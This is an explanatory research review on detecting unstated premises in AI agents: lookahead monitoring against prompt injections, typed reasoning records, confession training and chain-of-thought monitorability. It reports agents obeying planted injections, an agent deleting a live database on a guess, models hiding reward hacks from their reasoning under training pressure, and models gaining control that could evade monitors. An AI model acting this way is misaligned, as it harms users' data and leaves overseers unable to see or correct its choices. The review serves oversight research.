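Lookahead monitoring predicts what an agent will do without identifying what it has concluded. Software pauses the agent partway through its reasoning, makes several copies, lets each continue, and has another model judge what the copies do. If all of them make a harmful call, the original probably will too.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested this on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in something the agent reads. They paused Qwen3 agents 30, 50 and 70% of the way through their reasoning and ran four continuations from each point. The judge saw the user's request, the text containing the injection and the calls each continuation made, but it wasn't told which instruction the attacker had planted.

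Each monitor's score measures how well it could tell which of two runs from the same starting point obeyed the injection, with 0.5 meaning it was guessing. The estimated maximum score for any monitor, given the reasoning so far, was 0.78 in banking tasks at the 30% mark. With GPT-5 as the judge, lookahead always came within 0.04 of the estimated maximum. With Claude Opus 4.8, lookahead was 0.02 below the maximum on average, compared with 0.09 when the same model read the written reasoning. Lookahead scored higher than the strongest monitor that read the text in 16 of 18 comparisons, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

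Probing the model's hidden states gave no earlier warning than monitoring its text. Jia and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that probes would beat text monitors in the first fifth of the reasoning, but the probes did about as well as a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

In one banking run, the injection told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and decided that the user's message was unclear, but had written nothing about a password. Every model that read this text rated the risk near zero. But the lookahead judges were almost certain that the agent would change the password, and it did so in the original run and all four continuations. This is the study's closest example of a latent conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the agent had already decided. The injection was still in its input,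 so the agent may have decided later in each case.

Lookahead takes much more compute than reading the text, because each check needs several continuations and a judge call for each one, rather than a single call. The median reasoning in the banking tasks was 1,432 tokens, so finishing it four times from the 30% mark adds about 4,000 tokens, nearly three times the original. Following the copies over several turns also requires a safe replica of every system they might change. Judging only the current turn avoids the need for replicas, but it fell significantly short of the ceiling in three of nine comparisons. Jia and colleagues added lookahead after seeing their first results and tested it only on recorded runs, so it still needs a trial on live agents.

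The judge also has to recognise the harm. GPT-4o was a poor judge because it couldn't tell planted calls from requested ones, even when it saw the agent's actual calls. With the database agent, lookahead would easily predict the deletion, but a judge that saw only the disk figures and the host name might make the same assumption as the agent. It would need access to the inventory, and then the forecast would add little to a plain inventory check. Lookahead is more useful when the harm builds up over several steps. In the longer job, a forecast from step 9 might show that the agent was turning off the backup of a database it would later delete.

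### Choosing a method

| What the reviewer wants to find | Most suitable method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion someone can name in advance, such as "this is a test" | Linear probe | Hidden states and labelled examples |
| An intermediate word or number | Logit lens | Hidden states and the model's output matrix |
| Which attribute the model has linked to which person or thing | Propositional probe | Hidden states and a fixed list of categories |
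| The answer to a question that comes up during an investigation | Activation oracle | Hidden states and a specially trained copy of the model |
| A conclusion nobody expected | NLA, with a second method to check what it finds | Hidden states and two specially trained copies |
| A harmful action, whatever the reason for it | Lookahead | The ability to resume the agent mid-reasoning, and a capable judge |

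Compute requirements narrow the choice further. A probe needs little enough compute to run on every token. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In a transcript that long, an investigator would have to choose where to look, such as at the host name and the moments before the deletion. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) may reduce the compute needed for training by sharing one reader across several families of models.

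Every method in the table except lookahead needs hidden states, so a company that rents its model has to rely on the provider to run those methods. Many providers also don't let customers resume a model from the middle of its reasoning. But the company can rerun the agent from the last tool result if it can restore its systems to that point. How much the reruns reveal depends on the model. When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed an injection was fixed once it had read the injection, so a few reruns would usually predict what it did. With written reasoning, the figure fell to 62%, and the same agent could obey in one run and refuse in the next.

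## How would labelling each intermediate step expose hidden premises?

A company without access to the hidden states can still require the agent to state its reasons in a fixed format before any software carries out a deletion. If the format has a field for every premise the action needs, an empty field shows that a premise is missing. Researchers built records of this kind in the 1970s for programs whose reasoning was much easier to capture than a language model's.

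### Programs that kept their reasons

Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, described software that attaches a justification to each of a program's beliefs. A belief could rest on other beliefs, on a proof that it follows from certain hypotheses, or on the absence of some belief. The last option allowed default assumptions, such as "this part works unless something suggests otherwise". When one belief changed, the system rechecked whether every belief that depended on it still had support. After a contradiction, it traced the justifications back to the hypotheses that caused it.

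*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it rests on. For the database, let *N* be the assumption that host names describe what their hosts hold, and *I* the assumption that the company's inventory is up to date. The name "orders-test-02" and *N* imply that the database is disposable, so that conclusion gets the label {*N*}. The inventory entry and *I* imply that it is live, so that conclusion gets the label {*I*}. The database can't be both, so the system stores {*N*, *I*} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all hold. It then rules out anything that relies on both assumptions and keeps the other conclusions, without deciding which assumption is false.

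This worked because of a strict division of labour. The problem solver drew inferences and reported each one to the truth maintenance system, which stored it. According to de Kleer, difficulties arose when the problem solver could use the stored information to decide what to do next without reporting the decision, so he required it to report all such decisions. Connecting the two components was still hard in practice. In the 1992 workshop report *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, Paulokat mentions "a lot of problems" in doing so, despite more than a decade of theoretical work.

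A language model draws inferences while computing its hidden states, and no separate part of it records them. An agent can write a list of its beliefs and reasons, but the same model generates that list and can leave things out of it, as it can with any other text.

The old systems also didn't search for evidence. If nobody had queried the inventory, "disposable" would have stayed in the database with a justification attached. A version for agents therefore needs rules about what to check as well as what to write.

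### Four kinds of step

A minimal scheme needs four types of step.

| Type | Example | What it must cite |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "The disk is 94% full." | The tool result or instruction that contains it |
| Assumption | "Hosts with 'test' in their names hold only test data." | Nothing, but it must name a check that could refute it |
| Inference | "Removing this database will bring usage to 61%." | The earlier steps it follows from |
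| Decision | "Delete the database." | The steps that justify it |

Each step has four fields: the claim, its support, the agent's confidence in it, and the check the agent performed, if any. A decision also states whether anyone can undo it. Four rules govern how the agent may use the steps:

1. An observation may contain only what its source contains.
2. An inference must follow from the steps it cites. Anything else it needs becomes an assumption.
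3. When a step loses its support, so does every step that relies on it.
4. No irreversible action may rest on an unchecked assumption.

Software can enforce the fourth rule by keeping a simplified form of de Kleer's labels. Write *A*(*x*) for the set of assumptions that step *x* rests on. For an observation the set is empty, and for an assumption it contains only the assumption itself. For an inference or a decision that cites steps *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

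*A*(*x*) = *A*(*y*₁) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*y*ₙ)

An irreversible decision *d* may go ahead only if every assumption in *A*(*d*) has passed its check. A guess therefore stays visible however many inferences separate it from the action. De Kleer's full labels keep a separate set of assumptions for each way of reaching a conclusion, so a decision could go ahead if every assumption on one route had passed, even if some on another had not.

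The agent should query the inventory even if it is justifiably 99.9% sure, because a query takes very little effort compared with the harm of losing the orders.

### The deletion as a typed record

Put into this form, the database agent's three sentences and its action look like this:

| Step | Type | Claim | Support | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation | The disk is 94% full. | Output of the disk command | Matches the output |
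| 2 | Observation | The largest database takes up 330 GB, on orders-test-02. | Same output | Matches the output |
| 3 | Inference | Removing it will bring usage to 61%, below the limit. | Steps 1 and 2, and the instruction | Arithmetic is correct |
| 4 | Decision | Delete the database (irreversible). | Step 3 | None |

None of the four rules clearly stops this deletion. The fourth forbids relying on an unchecked assumption, but the agent left its premise out of the record, so *A*(4) is empty and the rule can't catch it.

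A requirement attached to the action exposes the gap. Suppose the company also requires a deletion to cite a step claiming that the data is safe to delete. The record has no such step, so the software rejects the record and returns it to the agent. The agent then adds step 5, an inference that the database is safe to delete, citing the host name in step 2.

This fails too, because a host's name does not establish what the host holds. For the inference to follow, the agent has to add a premise linking the name to the contents, as step 6: "A host with 'test' in its name holds only disposable data." This is an assumption, and its check field is empty. *A*(4) now contains step 6, and the fourth rule blocks the deletion until the agent tests that assumption.

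The agent queries the inventory and records the result as step 7, an observation that orders-test-02 holds the live orders. Step 6 has therefore failed its check, which leaves step 5 and the decision that depends on it unsupported.

The same links would help in the longer job, where the agent had turned off the database's backup before anyone noticed the mistake. If that decision also cited step 5, software could find it immediately, whereas someone reading an ordinary log would have to guess that the two were connected. The software should also list completed actions that have lost their support, so that someone can repair the damage.

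### Who notices that a premise is missing?

In the worked example, the company already required evidence that data was disposable before any deletion. It can't write such a requirement for every action. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a more general way to find missing premises, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. Toulmin called the usually unstated step from evidence to conclusion a warrant.

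The procedure first checks whether the evidence alone supports the claim. If it doesn't, an evaluator, which may be a language model, writes the smallest proposition that would connect them, called the warrant, and asks the agent whether it was assuming this. If the agent agrees, the record marks the warrant as "elicited". If the agent doesn't confirm it but the warrant is plausible, the record marks it as "reconstructed". If no plausible warrant would connect the evidence to the claim, the procedure rejects the step. A further score gives the share of the argument's essential parts that the evaluator had to supply, weighted by how much support each part provides.

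For the database, the evaluator would probably arrive at step 6 or something close to it. But "elicited" overstates what a language model's agreement shows, because an agent that had deleted the database out of habit might also agree when someone suggested a sensible reason. The PocketOS confession has the same weakness. The agent's answer matters less if it then has to test the premise, because the inventory entry refutes step 6 whether or not the agent ever believed it.

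The schema requires a record that includes a verdict before any lasting change, such as carrying out a plan or saving a memory. One possible verdict is "defer", which must name the evidence that would settle the matter. In an invented flood rescue, a forecast gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success through the shorter of two channels. The record also shows that the forecasting model had little basis for a prediction in these conditions. The software holds the boat and sends a drone, which finds the channel blocked, and the boat takes the longer route. The correction enters the record as a new version, so an auditor can still see the original forecast and the reason for the delay.

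Software that reads these records must treat an incomplete record as a refusal. It may also apply a stricter standard than the one used to reach the verdict, since a claim that is good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another.

Chang and Chang report no experiments, so nobody knows how often their procedure would find the right premise. They list results that would count against the design. For example, if a single model call wrote equally good records at similar cost, their eight-stage procedure would be unnecessary.

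### What a passed check proves

The strictest form of checking comes from the Curry-Howard correspondence, a link between logic and programming in which a proposition is a type and a proof is a program. A type is a label that limits what a program may do with a piece of data. A proof of "if *P*, then *Q*" is a program that takes evidence for *P* and returns evidence for *Q*, so software that checks the program's types also checks the proof.

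A delete command could have a type that demands such evidence:

delete : (*x* : Database) × Disposable(*x*) → Deleted(*x*)

To run it, the agent must supply a database *x* and a proof that *x* is disposable. The host name isn't such a proof. The agent could get past the check by declaring a rule that databases on hosts named "test" are disposable, but the rule would appear in the program, where a reviewer could object to it. The type check proves only that the conclusion follows from the declared premises, not that those premises are true.

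*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) tested a much simpler system on school mathematics. GPT-5 wrote its solutions as short programs. Software then checked that each step used an allowed operation on suitable inputs, that the units agreed, and that a chain of valid steps led from the numbers in the question to the answer. One problem describes a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones. The program multiplies 6 by 20, adds 67 and gets 187, and every check passes.

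A program that added 6, 20 and 67 to get 93 should pass as well. All three numbers are counts, the addition is correct, and a path leads from the question to the answer. The error is the unstated premise that the total is the sum of those three numbers. Even in arithmetic, a well-typed argument can rest on a misreading of the situation, the same mistake the database agent made.

The checks were still useful as a filter. Solutions that passed the stricter of two versions were right 91.6% of the time, against 42.4% for those that failed. With three attempts per question, the method gave no answer to 87 of the 199 questions because no solution passed, and it got 108 of the other 112 right. With the looser version, overall accuracy was 69.8%, and it fell to 41.2% without type checking. Perrier also compares these figures with 19.6% for GPT-5 when it gave only answers, but that gap includes the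 benefit of writing out any steps.

Perrier reports a ceiling of 40 to 60% on complete typing and suggests that much of the remaining reasoning involves implicit steps or leaps of common sense. This is discouraging for the database case, because those leaps are what the record needs to capture. Agents also often work in areas where nobody has defined the types.

Where formal types aren't available, a language model can judge whether each step of its own reasoning has enough support. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a system that does this before an agent commits to an answer. The model writes four candidate arguments in different styles, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence, and the system selects two that differ in structure. The same model then audits these for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning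 and unjustified inferences. For each fault, it identifies the step and states what would count as fixing it. The model rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit until it finds no more faults or reaches ten rounds.

In one case, the model had to give an arena's seating capacity. It guessed a range of 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The auditor flagged the guess, and the model replaced it with a figure from a source. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents.

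| Method | Exactly correct answers (%) | Arguments with no detected fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 38.3 | 24.9 |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1 | 36.7 |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0 | 33.7 |
| Full SAVER | 43.7 | 81.4 |

Repair more than doubled the share of arguments with no detected fault, but the answers were no more accurate. Part of the improvement comes from how it was measured, because Yuan and colleagues scored every method with the same auditing procedure that SAVER uses to decide when to stop. They call the repaired reasoning "faithful", meaning that the available evidence supports each step. Most research on written reasoning uses the word for text that accurately describes what produced the answer, and SAVER doesn't test for that. The unchanged accuracy is consistent with the model mostly keeping its answers and finding better arguments for them,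 although some answers may have improved while others got worse.

### Labels for where a claim came from

A record can also label each piece of text by its source, regardless of what the text claims. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent has read into trusted and external text. Trusted text comes from the user and from whoever deployed the agent. External text is everything the agent reads while working, including tool results. Anything the agent writes after reading external text also counts as external, even its reasoning.

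Under their rule, trusted text must authorise the kind of action and its target, while external text may supply the details. For example, suppose someone tells an agent to settle a bill by paying account B, but the bill names account C. The agent may take the amount from the bill, but not the recipient.

This approach suits latent conclusions because it doesn't need the agent to state them. Unlike tools that trust the company's own systems, this rule treats every tool result as external. The database agent read the host name in a tool result, so everything it wrote afterwards would count as external, including the phrase "test database" in its summary. Rewording the guess as a fact wouldn't give it more authority. The trusted instruction was to keep disk usage below 80%, and it didn't mention deletion or this database, so the rule would have stopped the agent if applied strictly.

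It would also have stopped the agent from deleting a file that was disposable. The company could leave such choices to the agent only by listing in advance what the agent may delete. The labels are also coarse, because after the first tool result a careful deduction and a wild guess get the same label.

PROVISO learns from examples with known outcomes rather than enforcing the rule step by step. It uses the source labels as part of its input and compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 13.84 points above the best competing method's at spotting malicious add-ons for agents and 7.07 points above it at spotting unsafe tool calls. The other two tasks were about harmful requests and planted instructions. The results are encouraging for security, but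 they are weaker evidence that the system would catch an honest misreading of a host name.

### Justification and cause

The main objection to all these schemes is that labels apply only to claims the agent has stated, and the agent may state claims that it didn't base its choice on. Suppose it picks a database to delete because of the host name, and the software requires a premise. The agent writes that the company's retention policy lets it delete this database, then checks the policy and confirms this. The record now contains a sound argument for the deletion, but the policy played no part in the agent's choice.

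An action is justified if the stated premises are true and support it, and a typed record can provide that justification. But the premises explain why the agent took the action only if changing them would have changed what it did, and establishing that takes an intervention. Perrier similarly concedes that the typed reasoning need not be what drives the model.

Justification is enough for the deletion. The company wants to keep its orders, and they are safe if the policy allows the deletion and covers everything the company cares about. The same is true of any action whose requirements people can list in advance and check against something the agent doesn't control. For example, a bank can approve a payment by confirming the recipient and the amount, without knowing what prompted the agent to propose it.

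Checking that an agent's action is justified can miss a hidden premise when the agent could have justified several actions. Suppose a bank's guidelines let its agent approve or refuse applicants whose income is slightly below a threshold. The agent refuses one such applicant, citing the income, and approves another with the same income as a reasonable exception. If the agent really refused the first applicant because of a guess about their ethnicity, no check on either record would find the discrimination, because the guidelines permit both decisions. The bank could look for it by rerunning the application with a different surname.

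The cause also matters for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that picks databases by name will keep proposing the wrong ones, so its safety will depend on the check working every time.

An agent that can keep proposing premises until one passes may also get a false one accepted by chance. If a check accepts 2% of false premises, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 20 false premises has a 33% chance of getting at least one accepted. The record should therefore keep the failed attempts. A deletion whose justification passed only on the twentieth try deserves a person's attention, even if the final argument looks sound.

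### How finely should an agent divide its steps?

A step that combines several claims can hide a premise even when its label is correct. "Safe to delete" might mean that the database holds no live data, that no other program reads from it, or that no law requires the company to keep it. An agent could check one of these and mark the whole step as passed. Chang and Chang give a similar example, a sentence arguing that schools should fund music because pupils who take music lessons score higher in mathematics. They split it into a statistic, a claim that the lessons cause the higher scores, and a recommendation. The statistic may be true even if the lessons make no difference to the scores.

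This division has no natural end. The premise that test hosts hold only test data depends on people renaming hosts when their use changes, which depends on how the company trains its staff. In practice, the agent can stop when a single observation can settle each remaining assumption. It doesn't need to study the company's naming habits if it can look up what this host holds in the inventory.

Dividing steps more finely also creates more labels to get wrong. If an agent mislabels 5% of its assumptions as observations, and its errors are independent, a decision that rests on ten assumptions has a 40% chance of including at least one that escapes the check. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing each observation with its source, such as a tool result that contains "the disk is 94% full" but not "this is a test database." Checking whether an inference follows from the steps it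 cites is harder, and a model that judges this may share the agent's blind spots. Chang and Chang write that gates "verify field consistency, not field truth," so a false entry can also pass if it is consistent with the rest of the record.

Full checking takes a lot of compute. If every draft, audit and repair in SAVER takes one model call, four candidates and ten rounds on two of them come to 44 calls for a single answer. Chang and Chang propose running inexpensive tests on everything and expensive ones only where the stakes justify them. If *c*₀ is the cost of screening a passage, *p* the share of passages that contain an argument, *c*₁ the cost of testing one, *q* the share of arguments that need a full debate between models, and *c*₂ the cost of the debate, then

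average cost ≈ *c*₀ + *pc*₁ + *pqc*₂

With invented costs of 1, 20 and 500, *p* at 10% and *q* at 5%, the average cost is 5.5 per passage, compared with 521 for running everything on every passage. A company could save more by asking for typed records only before irreversible actions. The maintenance agent could then list databases and measure disks without justifying each command.

The format can also make the model's work worse. In Perrier's tests, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 48.9% when the system imposed a rigid grammar on the steps instead of looser constraints. An agent could avoid this by reasoning freely and filling in the typed record afterwards. But by then it may already have chosen its action, and the premises it enters could be ones it has only just thought of. Such a record can still stop an unjustified deletion, but it is poor evidence of why the agent proposed the deletion.

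## Can models be prompted or trained to state what they have concluded?

Before building a system of typed records, the company could try adding one line to its agent's instructions: "Before you delete anything, list what you are assuming." It can do this even with a rented model. Developers control the training, so they can also reward a model for disclosing what it has concluded.

### Asking before and asking afterwards

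If the agent answers before the deletion, its answer becomes part of its input and can still change the decision, and software or a person can check it. An answer after the deletion can only help an investigator, and the model writes it already knowing what went wrong, as with the PocketOS confession.

Models can reveal much more when asked directly than they do unprompted. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised far more tests when AISI asked it afterwards than it had mentioned unprompted. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) similarly found that monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning about follow-up questions. However, asking "was this a test?" may give the model the idea instead of revealing that it already had it. "What are you assuming?" is less leading, but the model then has to choose which of its many assumptions to mention. The database agent could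 truthfully answer that it assumes the disk reading is current and the delete command works, and leave out its assumption about the host name.

Making a model explain itself can also change its decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up or stay silent, for example when someone gets a fact wrong. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the decision points in their dataset. They used Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or answer immediately, and also trained a version of it on the decisions alone. The overall score in the table, macro-F1, weights speaking and staying silent equally and has a maximum of 1.

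| Model | Reasons first | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 98.9% | 2.6% | 0.096 |
| Original | Yes | 23.2% | 57.9% | 0.536 |
| Trained on decisions | No | 27.6% | 7.9% | 0.620 |
| Trained on decisions | Yes | 62.4% | 23.7% | 0.367 |

The original model almost always spoke when it answered immediately, but missed more than half of its opportunities to speak when it reasoned first. Because the model makes different decisions in the two modes, its written reasoning can't explain its immediate answers. Similarly, prompting the database agent to state its assumptions might make it safer, but the new logs would be weak evidence of why it had deleted databases before.

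The reasoning seems to help form the decision. Before the original model wrote anything, a probe predicted its decision hardly better than a classifier that saw only the conversation (an AUC of 0.664 against 0.631). After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, although by then it could have picked up the decision from what the model had just written. Mendi and Bent also replaced parts of the reasoning with filler of the same length. Keeping the first half of the real text had a modest but statistically reliable effect, moving decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning. In the version trained on decisions, a probe could predict the choice almost perfectly before any reasoning, so an explanation from that model would probably come too late to influence the choice.

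Prompting larger models to reason didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.462 to 0.501, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.436 to 0.288 because it interrupted even more often. Both models are old by late 2026, and the conversations were synthetic. For deletions, more caution would be worth some wasted disk space, but GPT-5.1's result shows that reasoning doesn't always make a model more cautious.

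### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own conduct. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession that covers the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession for honesty. OpenAI uses that score to train only the confession, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

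A model that cheats and admits it can therefore earn both rewards. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds. They expect this training to make confessions as honest as possible.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether the number was right or wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

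Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it failed to confess. For example, if it broke instructions in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

A further experiment trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers got worse while the judge's scores for them rose. An equally weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more honest, and by the end of training the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken an instruction. Admitting that it had fooled the judge was apparently the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

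Confessions also worked when the model had answered without writing any reasoning. This is promising for latent conclusions, because a confession doesn't have to copy something the model has already written.

The main obstacle is the model's limited knowledge of itself. Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The database agent would be in the second group. It could review its instruction to keep disk usage below 80%, see that usage was now 61%, and honestly report success. It should list its assumption about the host name under "uncertainties", but it would do so only if it recognised that the assumption was uncertain.

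The judge can't identify conclusions that the agent fails to report. OpenAI's method works without labels for whether the model complied, because an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a convincing false one. That may not be true for latent conclusions. "I assumed the name was accurate" and "I assumed the largest database was the least important" are equally easy to write, and the transcript supports neither over the other, so a judge that sees only the transcript would have to reward both.

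### Why good-looking reasoning can omit more

Developers could also score the written reasoning and penalise an agent for writing "I'm guessing from the name that this is a test copy." The agent can avoid the penalty by checking the inventory, or by continuing to guess without writing the sentence. The second is easier if the agent doesn't need the sentence to make its choice. A grader that sees only the text can't distinguish the two, so it may reward the omission.

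Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible for scoring, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

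A small amount of training pressure on a model's reasoning may do little harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would reduce monitorability, and it still aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning.

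Scoring agents on how well they support their reasoning can have the same side effect. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect the interests of the people they act for, and measured how well the facts they cited supported each stated reason. Among correct decisions, average support rose from 0.76–0.81 to 0.94–0.99 after training. The agents chose better evidence, but they also gave fewer reasons, and part of the improvement came from leaving out poorly supported ones. The database agent's three sentences about disk space would score very well on this measure, and adding the guess that mattered would lower the score.

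### Rewarding reasoning that makes a difference

A more promising target is reasoning that affects the decision. Mendi and Bent gave a model 1 point for a correct decision, or 1.3 if the decision changed when they cut its reasoning short, and nothing for a wrong one. The bonus didn't improve the model's decisions or make them depend more on the reasoning. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model could earn the bonus by relying on the presence of a block of reasoning, whatever the block contained.

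Their training method also had trouble correcting confident mistakes. It sampled eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the model made the same wrong choice in all eight attempts, they all scored zero, and it learned nothing from that problem. An agent that trusted host names every time would not be corrected, because none of its attempts would contain the better behaviour.

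Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps predict the model's output. For a prompt *x*, they sample *n* attempts, each with reasoning *z*ᵢ and output *o*ᵢ. The reward for attempt *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1 / |*o*ᵢ|) × [log *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1 / *n*) Σₖ *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts.

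Suppose the database agent makes two attempts, deleting the database in one and querying the inventory in the other. If it writes the same three sentences about disk space in both, the deletion is equally likely after either text, so its reward is zero. Now suppose the agent writes before the deletion that the name marks a test copy, and writes in the other attempt that the name proves nothing. If the probability of deletion is 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5. If we treat the deletion as a single token, its reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59.

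The method also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from turning its reasoning into a private code. Training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model isn't exposed to a particular monitor that it could learn to evade.

Anwar and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable it was, and the combined score on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then tried to reverse the decline with new training, which recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

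They also tested a small coding model that had learned to pass visible tests with faulty programs and hide this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of these cases before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. For a version rewarded only for writing more, whose reasoning ended up about as long, the monitor caught just 3.9% of cases. The improvement from the new training is substantial, but the monitor still missed most cases.

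The reward can fail to bring out latent conclusions because it depends on predicting the output, not on explaining it. The sentence "I will delete orders-test-02" makes the deletion as predictable as a statement of the premise would, and might earn the same reward. A supervisor who read it could stop the deletion, but would still not know what the agent had assumed about the database.

### Longer reasoning and control over it

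*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A premise has more chances to appear in a longer text, but it may still be left out. In Anthropic's tests, for example, some long reasoning omitted the hint.

A separate concern is whether a model can control what it writes while it reasons. Researchers test this by giving it a problem and a rule about its reasoning, such as not using a certain word. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models followed such rules poorly, and that reinforcement learning made them worse at it. This was reassuring, because a model that can't follow such a rule would probably also struggle to deliberately keep an incriminating thought out of its reasoning.

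By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. Better text prediction and some architecture changes also help models reason without writing, so OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

The increase in control was already large in GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI figures showing that Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Intelligence alone probably doesn't explain these differences. Cheng reported in October 2026 that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist.

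The first evidence on whether prompting makes models more open about their reasoning is discouraging. Monitors caught less of Astra's reward hacking when OpenAI prompted it to be less monitorable than when OpenAI prompted it to be more monitorable, but the request for more openness didn't seem to improve on Astra's usual behaviour. This is discouraging because a model with more control over its reasoning should also be able to follow an instruction to state its assumptions.

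OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. One measures what a model can work out when it isn't allowed to write, and the other measures how well it follows rules about its reasoning. A model that scores highly on both could still write down everything important, and one that scores poorly on both could still leave out a short inference, because guessing from a host name takes little unwritten reasoning and no deliberate control. The proxies are therefore more informative about long hidden plans than about small unstated premises like the database agent's.

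### What it would cost to keep conclusions in text

Asking an agent to list its assumptions costs the company running it little if the company asks only when the answer matters. Suppose a job has 300 tool calls, three of them irreversible, and each list takes 100 tokens. Asking before every call would add 30,000 tokens, but asking before only the irreversible ones would add 300. Checking the assumptions would take longer than writing them.

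Developers have a reason to keep a model's reasoning short, because shorter reasoning makes the model faster and cheaper to run. Anwar and colleagues recovered just over half of the lost monitorability on science questions, but they had to give up about a fifth of the token savings. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes another option, which is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute overall.

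Getting a model to state its reasoning sometimes means accepting lower accuracy. In Mendi and Bent's tests, the version trained on decisions alone scored 0.620, compared with 0.536 for the original model with its reasoning. A company that chose the more accurate model would have no reasoning to read. This doesn't apply to every task, since models often need to write out the steps to solve a hard problem. The conflict between accuracy and readable reasoning is sharpest for quick, repetitive decisions that a model can learn to make directly, and an agent may make hundreds of those in a single job.

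General ability is the largest thing developers might have to sacrifice to keep a model's reasoning visible. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that better text prediction in a base model (a model before its later training) consistently leads to a finished model that can do more without writing out its reasoning. Better prediction is one of the main ways developers improve their models, so few would give it up to keep reasoning visible.

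Developers have more choice over architecture. A looped model, for example, runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. If a model with 32 layers ran all of them twice, its limit would rise from 32 dependent steps to 64 without writing any extra text. Astra reportedly uses a small amount of looping, though OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability has been minimal. A developer could reject such a design and lose only the ability that the extra passes would have added.

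*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Outsiders can judge those effects only if developers measure them and publish the results. draganover wants every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, the relationship between how well its base models predict text and how long a task its finished models can do without writing out their reasoning.
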